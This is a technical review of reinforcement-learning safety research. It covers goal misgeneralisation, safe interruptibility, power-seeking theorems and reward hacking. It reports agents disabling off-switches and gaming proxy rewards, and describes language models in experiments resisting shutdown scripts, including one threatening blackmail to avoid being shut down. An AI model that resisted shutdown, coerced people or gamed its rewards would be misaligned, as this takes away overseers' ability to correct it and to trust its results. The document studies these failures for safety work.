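Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep agents. One used CoinRun, a game that generates a new level for each run, in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The coin had some influence, since the agent collected it slightly more often than a policy that could not see it.

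Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Without this change, varying the layout, enemies and obstacles did not help, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the corner |
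| Maze with coloured objects | The goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | It chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless |

Choosing the yellow gem is a failure only if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow", and nothing in the training data shows which they meant. The key example shows that an agent can also learn to pursue a means to the reward as if it were the goal. Collecting keys led to rewards in training, and the agent encountered keys more often than rewards.

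The actor and the critic in CoinRun had also learned different goals. The critic gave high values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached it, leaving the area that the critic valued most. An assessor therefore can't infer the policy's goal from the critic's values.

### Atari games made easier

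In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents mainly on easier versions of games, since an agent may do badly in a harder version simply because of the difficulty. They created about 30 variants of 17 games with HackAtari, their tool for changing values in the console's memory while a game runs. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only.

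The table gives each agent's typical score in the original game and then in the variant. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects data from many copies of a game at once.

| Variant | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
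| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | – | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Some variants also remove chances to score, such as enemies that earn points when hit, but the human results suggest this isn't the main reason the agents' scores fell. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variant for 15 minutes each. Their scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Everyone played the original first, so practice may account for some of the gains, but it can't explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

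In Pong, the cause of the failure is known. The agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, whose height is a good guide to the ball's because the computer moves the paddle up or down to follow the ball. When the paddle stopped moving, DQN lost about 86% of its lead over random play, assuming random play scores the same in both versions of the game. IMPALA lost about 10%. This is shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happened to accompany the relevant information in training. Importance maps, a common way of explaining an agent's choices, mark the parts of the screen that most affect a decision. They would have missed the problem because they highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be watching the ball.

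IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average, but its score dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of its training might explain its advantage over the other agents, but they did not test these features separately, and IMPALA's network also differed from those of the other agents.

SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and choose actions with a decision tree. Colour changes hardly affect such object-centric agents, but many gameplay changes still affect them.

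Blüml and colleagues describe all these failures as misalignment, but a low score doesn't show whether an agent lost its competence or pursued another goal. The Pong agents lost competence, since they still tried to return the ball but could no longer tell where it was. The Kangaroo scores fit either explanation. The agents had learned to fight monkeys rather than rescue the young kangaroo, and the game awards points for both.

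Delfosse and colleagues have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules. In tests on 15 of them, PPO agents trained on the unmodified games again did worse on most of the modified versions, including easier ones. In some games, such as Kangaroo, agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten version as in the original. This suggests that the shortcuts come from the design of the games rather than from quirks of the old emulator.

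### Predicting preferences from training history

Most of these studies train an agent on one task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how an agent behaves after training on two tasks in a row, and whether that behaviour is predictable. Brown and Young trained PPO agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in randomly generated mazes. They first trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on eight second goals, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

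Each test maze contained two objects, and the measure was which one the agent reached first. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes per pair.

Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

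P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under this rule, an agent that picks a cross over a diamond 73% of the time and a diamond over a ring 73% of the time should pick the cross over the ring 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents and excludes 190 others because they were trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

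Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and they kept preferences from earlier training. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond became more attracted to red after further training on a red cross, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

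To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the model reaches the goal with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training then maximises

p + τ h(p)

where h is the entropy of p, which is highest at 50%. The derivative of this expression with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training raises the goal's value until v = 1/τ and then stops. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a limit of about 1.43.

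A fitted similarity table K determines how the increase spreads to other features. If φ marks the features of the goal and φ′ those of another object, the other object's value changes by

(1/τ − v) × φ′Kφ / φKφ

For a red cross, the table has entries of 4.5 for red with red, 8.9 for cross with cross and −0.4 for red with cross. The shape therefore gets 67% of the increase and the colour 33%. If all values start at zero, which slightly simplifies the fitted model, training gives these results:

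| Training | Red | Cross shape | Diamond shape | Red cross in total | Red diamond in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | 1.43 | 0.42 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.67 |

In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins, so there is less left to learn and the cross shape ends up at only 0.36. The diamond shape keeps nearly all its value because the second stage gives the agent no reason to avoid diamonds. When both objects are present, this model picks the old goal in about 56% of the runs where it reaches one of them, although the last stage of training rewarded only the new one.

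Across all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so knowing the earlier goals helped far more than knowing their order. The method did almost as well on training histories that weren't used to fit it. A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing.

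These are good results for such a small model, but the setting suits it, since every object is a simple combination of colour and shape. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent. Even so, the study gives assessors a reason to ask for an agent's whole training history and not just its final reward.

### Training on the worst level

Varying the coin's position corrects the CoinRun agent, but the designer has to know that the position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training objective that should find the necessary levels automatically. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative uses regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret,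 and the agent trains to minimise it.

Ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the corner of a maze in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal on those levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum, it can produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the same can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal (here, reaching the cheese) from the other goal (reaching the corner) is no larger than the training tolerance. If such levels are common after deployment, the policy can lose most of its return. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions, not that it will occur.

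Minimax regret counts rare levels as much as common ones. A perfect policy that can see the whole level has zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, and also on any mix of levels. It can't make up for ignoring the cheese on some levels by doing well on others.

An adversary that minimised the agent's return would choose levels that no agent can solve. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that regret is low on such levels because even the best policy fails, and low on trivial levels because the agent already succeeds. Regret is highest on levels that are hard but solvable.

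The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and the reward has to be correct on those levels. If the agent sees only part of a level, the bound also has to include the regret that no policy could avoid. Most importantly, training must get close to the minimax optimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states a related guarantee, that the agent can solve every solvable level. This holds only if the agent and adversary reach an equilibrium where neither can do better by changing only its own policy, and deep learning does not ensure that they reach one.

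Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training mix in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed varies by task.

They compared this with two regret-based methods. One saves high-regret levels and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also edits saved levels to make similar ones. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, both methods prevented the problem when 1% of training levels separated the goals. When a separate program solved each level to calculate the exact regret, ACCEL prevented the problem in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

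Realistic tasks have no such solver, so the adversary has to estimate the regret, for example as the best return so far on a level minus the agent's current average. If the agent has had a return of 0.2 on every attempt at a level, this estimate is zero even when a return of 1 is possible. In the world with keys and chests, where good runs rarely happen by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The methods also fail if the training mix contains no separating levels, unless the edits can create some.

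### What a test suite can establish

A test can distinguish two goals only if they require different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this formally in a lemma. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. Tests on levels drawn from the same source as the training levels can miss this. Suppose one level in 10,000 requires different actions for the two goals. A suite of 300 random levels then has only a 3% chance of including such a level. If the agent passes all 300, its failure rate on that mix of levels is probably below 1%, but it could still fail on every level where the goals require different actions.

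A more informative test suite separates things that went together in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. If instruction A always came with visual cue A in training, and instruction B with cue B, the test pairs instruction A with cue B. The shortcut rate is the share of runs in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. If 100 such runs give 40 successes and 50 shortcuts, the other 10 failed for some other reason, such as incompetence.

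Tests like these can prove that an agent relies on a particular cue, but they can't rule out every misleading cue, because someone has to think of each one before testing it. Ten features that always appear together make 45 pairs to separate. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the best policy, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Once developers start training on published variants, good results on those variants become much weaker evidence, a risk that Blüml and colleagues acknowledge for HackAtari.

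Brown and Young's results give some reason to generalise from tests, since preferences on some pairs of objects predicted most of the preferences on other pairs. But all the pairs came from the same small family of colours and shapes, and about one prediction in ten was still wrong.

If people can read a policy, they can find some of its faults without having to guess which test would expose them. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees as policies, including one for a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree's rules showed that the agent had learned to solve this particular grid but not to look for the goal. This restores part of the ability to inspect a policy that tables offered, but only for policies small enough to read.

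## Theorems about shutdown and power-seeking, tested on deep agents

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Two theorems matter for safety because they concern agents that people may want to stop. One shows that Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions, and the other shows that optimal policies avoid shutdown for most reward functions. Both proofs assume idealised agents.

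### When interruptions become part of the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person switches the robot off and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying a box then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers wanted it to carry boxes in, but it learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

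Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. While it lasts, a fixed interruption policy chooses the actions, for example by standing still. The probability of action a in state s becomes

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the operator calls for an interruption in state s and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if π approaches optimal behaviour for the uninterrupted task, even though the agent learns from interrupted experience and θ rises towards 1. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

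A task with two states shows how interruptions can change what an agent chooses. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, where a gives 1 again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. Suppose interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b, which gives no reward there. If they happen at least half the time, always choosing a is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses b and never enters state 2, the only state where it can be interrupted.

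Q-learning and Sarsa value the step into state 2 differently:

Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × max over a′ of Q(2, a′)

Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × Q(2, action actually taken next)

When an interruption forces b, Q-learning updates only the entry for b in state 2. This is harmless because b gives no reward there, whether the agent or the interruption chooses it. The entry for a still converges to 2. Q-learning uses the maximum entry, so its target for entering state 2 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 however often interruptions occur. Sarsa uses the value of b instead, which is at most 1, so its target after an interruption is at most 1.5. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by drawing the next action in Sarsa's target from π instead of using the action that the interruption forced.

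### What the proof requires

The proof assumes the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning to converge, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent's own policy must become greedy over time, but the agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

Endless exploration conflicts with a reliable off-switch, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point may never learn what lies beyond it. The proof therefore allows θ to approach 1 only slowly. Under one permitted schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log t, about 7% of attempts to stop the agent still fail after a million steps. Another schedule counts visits to each state, and its failure rate falls to 0.1% after a million visits to the same state. The theorem doesn't cover an off-switch that must work every time during training.

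The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct. If an operator stops a safely interruptible robot just before it hits somebody, the robot learns nothing from the interruption itself. Unless the reward penalises collisions, the robot will try the same thing again.

Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. They left open the question of how to handle scheduled interruptions, since an agent that expects to stop at 2 a.m. should prepare for it.

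The guarantee of safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Using Q-learning in each car would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's car. The researchers prove that discarding the affected experience restores safe interruptibility, provided the agents can detect interruptions.

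### Nine small worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested deep agents on the theorem's prediction and seven other safety problems. Their worlds are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, with episodes of up to 100 steps. In most of them, each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. A performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers wanted. It differs from the reward in the first five tasks below and matches it in the other four.

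The agents were A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Both used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds, then removed the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C sometimes collapsed. Removing these runs makes the learning curves easier to read but leaves out the ones that would interest a safety assessor most.

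| Task | Intended behaviour | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Ignore a button that disables interruptions | A2C pressed it, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | Push a box only where it can go back | Both ignored whether the push was reversible |
| Absent supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut at all times | Both took it when the supervisor was absent |
| Boat race | Complete laps of a track | Both went back and forth instead |
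| Tomato watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | Both used a bucket that hides dry tomatoes |
| Whisky and gold | Avoid whisky that makes actions random | Rainbow drank it; with a Sarsa update it did not |
| Lava world | Cross safely after the bridge moves one cell | Both failed |
| Friend or foe | Find a reward placed by a friend, by an enemy or at random | A2C came close to the optimum in all three rooms; Rainbow did badly against the enemy |
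| Island navigation | Reach the goal without ever touching water | Both reached it, but entered the water over 100 times in training |

In the off-switch world, the agent has to pass through a cell that stops it half the time. If stopped, it stays there until the episode ends and keeps losing 1 point per step. It can disable the mechanism by taking a detour to a button. A2C learned to take the detour and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicts.

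Rainbow's success depended on which action the program stored in the replay memory. When an interruption overrode the agent's choice of "left" with "up", the original program stored "left". The agent would then have learned that "left" often leaves it in place, so interruptions would have lowered the value of that route. Leike and colleagues changed the program to store the action that the agent executed. Moving up leaves the agent in the same cell, so storing "up" gives it an accurate record.

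Leike and colleagues also switched off Rainbow's standard multi-step targets, which add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. A three-step target includes rewards from actions the agent did not choose, so the theorem's argument no longer applies. They report the effect of three-step targets only for the whisky task, not for the off-switch. Still, an assessor can't infer from the name "Q-learning" that a deep agent is safely interruptible, and has to check how it stores actions and computes targets.

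### Where ignoring one's own behaviour is a fault

In the whisky world, drinking earns 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning computes its values as if the agent will act greedily after drinking and walk straight to the gold, which makes the 5 points pure gain. Sarsa's values include the effect of the random actions. This repeats the cliff-walking result with a deep network. With three-step targets, Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

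The same property therefore helps in one task and harms in the other. The maximum in Q-learning's target leaves out both interruptions by people and the agent's own unreliability, but a designer wants the agent to ignore only the interruptions.

In the two reward-gaming tasks, the agents found loopholes. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as completing laps. In the garden, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and standing in the bucket cell makes them all look watered. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can seem unfair, since nothing in the reward distinguishes the bucket from a clever sprinkler. The agents failed as expected when optimising a faulty reward, and deep learning did not correct the problem.

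The lava world is a simple case of the distribution shift described in the last section. The agents were trained with the bridge in one place. When the bridge was moved up or down by one cell, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. An agent that stands still for the whole episode gets −100. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it pushed against the same wall until time ran out.

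### Why language models fall outside the theorem

Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily satisfy their definition of safe interruptibility. These methods learn from the rewards of whole runs and don't take a maximum that would filter out an interruption. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. A shutdown script ends seven of the attempts, which get a reward of 0. In the eighth, the model disables the script, finishes the task and gets a reward of 1. GRPO gives every token of the eighth attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and every token of the others about −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to disable the script, much as A2C learned to press the button.

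The theorem's other conditions also fail. A language model can't try every token after every possible text infinitely often. It may also read about a planned shutdown in an email or program file and can respond before anything overrides its actions.

The evidence on language models therefore comes from experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews several of them. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

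Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a more systematic study in 2026. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

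The models may have resisted shutdown because they value their own survival, or because they were following the instruction to solve the problems and treated the script as an obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found evidence for the second explanation in 2025. The resistance disappeared when they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the model. An agent trying to survive should have resisted at least as much after being told this.

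Thorstad concludes that the evidence for shutdown resistance in catastrophic situations is weak. The main study used one kind of task, in which resistance did no serious harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. This conclusion is fair for existential catastrophe, but an assessor of an ordinary product has a lower threshold for concern. An off-switch that depends on careful wording is already a defect, whatever the cause. The experiments also can't show what happens inside the models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

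### Counting reward functions

The second theorem starts from the environment instead of the learning rule. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, they average over possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of ( V∗(s) − R(s) )

V∗ is the optimal value under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

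Suppose the reward of each state is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so the agent collects the same reward forever. V∗(s) − R(s) is then γR(s)/(1 − γ), and POWER is the average of R(s), or 1/2. If the agent can choose between staying in its current state and moving to a second state for good, it picks the larger of two rewards. The larger reward averages 2/3, so the agent's current state has a POWER of 2/3.

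These figures depend on how we draw the rewards, so the main theorem uses a symmetry argument instead. A simplified Pac-Man game has three final outcomes. Going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If a reward function makes death the best outcome, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, swapping death's reward with that of either fruit makes going right optimal. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, death is best in two and a fruit is best in four. If survivors could reach a thousand outcomes and every outcome had a different reward, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

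Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the task, and the options after the first include a relabelled copy of all the options after the second. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of assigning its rewards to the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A related result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. For any one state that leads only to itself, such as shutdown, most assignments give optimal policies that do not end up there.

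"Most" refers to a count of reward assignments, and designers don't choose these at random. If the designer gives shutdown the highest reward, the optimal policy shuts down. In a tabular task with a known reward, we can compute the optimal policy and don't need the theorem. The theorem is useful when we know the environment but not the reward that the agent will optimise.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies take power away from other agents. They gave an example in which moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

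### From optimal to trained policies

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and wrote that since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorem alone does not support that claim, because it does not account for how training selects a policy.

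In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its inputs, such as the rewards for different outcomes, can switch its choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. If every input that leads to the small set can be permuted in n distinct ways that lead to the larger set, at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to the small one. A retargetable procedure need not maximise anything and can even choose outcomes at random, but a program that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable.

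Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to deep agents playing Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no permutation of the item rewards can make it leave. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms but stays in the first because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore to seek power under a larger share of reward functions. They present parts of this argument as speculation, and support it with a partly formal analysis, not with trained networks.

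The extension removes the assumption that agents are optimal, but its count of inputs still doesn't account for which ones developers use. In the same paper, Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network's weights during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to include training in the theorem. They assume that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Thorstad explains that the proof treats all such goals as equally likely. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to gives a goal that favours continuing, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. Neither state occurred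 in training, so both goals fit the training rewards. If there are many such states the agent can keep returning to, only a small minority of goals favour shutdown.

Thorstad objects that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. The experiments in the last section partly support this objection. Brown and Young predicted about 88% of their agents' preferences from their training histories, which would be impossible if all compatible goals were equally likely. But CoinRun's agents reliably ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, so learning can favour the wrong goal just as systematically. An assessor can't work out which goal training favours by counting the compatible ones.

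*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the count also depends on how we model the environment. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the task, so the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. A sensible agent might value all these states equally and see no advantage in having so many. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the same objection applies to the original shutdown argument.

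The underlying concern remains despite this objection, because resources and continued operation do help with many goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites some direct evidence from a later experiment, in which language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Such tests measure the tendency to seek power in a particular model, which the theorems can't do.

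### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

Some designers try to directly remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the prospects of continuing to those of shutdown will reliably try to prevent shutdown. One assumption is that the agent has no aversion to interfering with the shutdown button in itself. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes could change its preference when it receives one.

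Thornley's proposed solution does not rely on such values. It gives the agent preferences only between runs of the same length, so the agent has no reason to make a run longer or shorter. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep agents this way in 2026, in small grids where a button changes the length of the run. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the run lengths, which is highest when the agent makes each length equally likely. They measured usefulness by the number of coins the agent collected relative to the best policy for the same run length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

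Thorstad points out that these agents can lose much of their ordinary performance. If a short run allows one coin and a long run allows ten, an ordinary agent makes the run long and collects ten, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. The neutral agent still receives the maximum usefulness score, because it collects every coin available at the length it chose.

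## When the reward is wrong: exact optimisers and trained networks

A safely interruptible agent with a faulty reward still pursues that reward, and the theorems about power-seeking take the reward as given. A faulty reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Deep agents did this in the boat and tomato garden gridworld tests, but an agent using a table with only three states can do it too.

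### A robot that covers its camera

A cleaning robot starts in a dirty room. At each step it can clean, which works half the time, or cover its camera, which always works. Once either action succeeds, the robot stays in the new state forever. The designers want a clean room, so the true reward is 1 for every step in a clean room and 0 otherwise. The robot can't measure this directly, so it instead gets a proxy reward of 1 for every step in which the camera shows no dirt. The two rewards differ only when the camera is covered.

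With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10, so covering the camera has a proxy return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The return V from cleaning satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V), which gives 8.18.

| Policy in the dirty room | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Cover the camera | 9 | 0 |

Value iteration therefore converges to covering the camera, which is the optimal policy for the MDP as written. A better vacuum cleaner would not help, because covering the camera earns more reward unless cleaning works every time, and even then the two policies only tie.

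With a table, the designers can find this exploit before they build the robot. They solve the MDP, read "cover the camera" in the policy and set the reward for that state to 0.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy rules out such exploits. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two disagree about the order of some pair of policies π and π′:

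J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the expected return. A proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot can pick any set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room is then worth more than the other two combined.

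Even the safe cases fail once the robot can act at random. For example, with the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has a return of 0.5 on both measures. The policy that does less useful work therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem in finite MDPs. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

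A return is a weighted sum in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the agent collects it. By slightly changing its action probabilities, an agent can trade a little of one reward for a little of another. Unless the proxy and the true reward agree on every exchange rate, some trade raises one return and lowers the other. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, it can't always make these small trades. For any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy whose ranking is simpler than the true one, or at least different from it.

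The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on its proxy and well on the true reward. This makes the proxy hackable, but it is not a practical concern. The theorem shows that an exploit nearly always exists, but how likely training is to find it is an empirical question.

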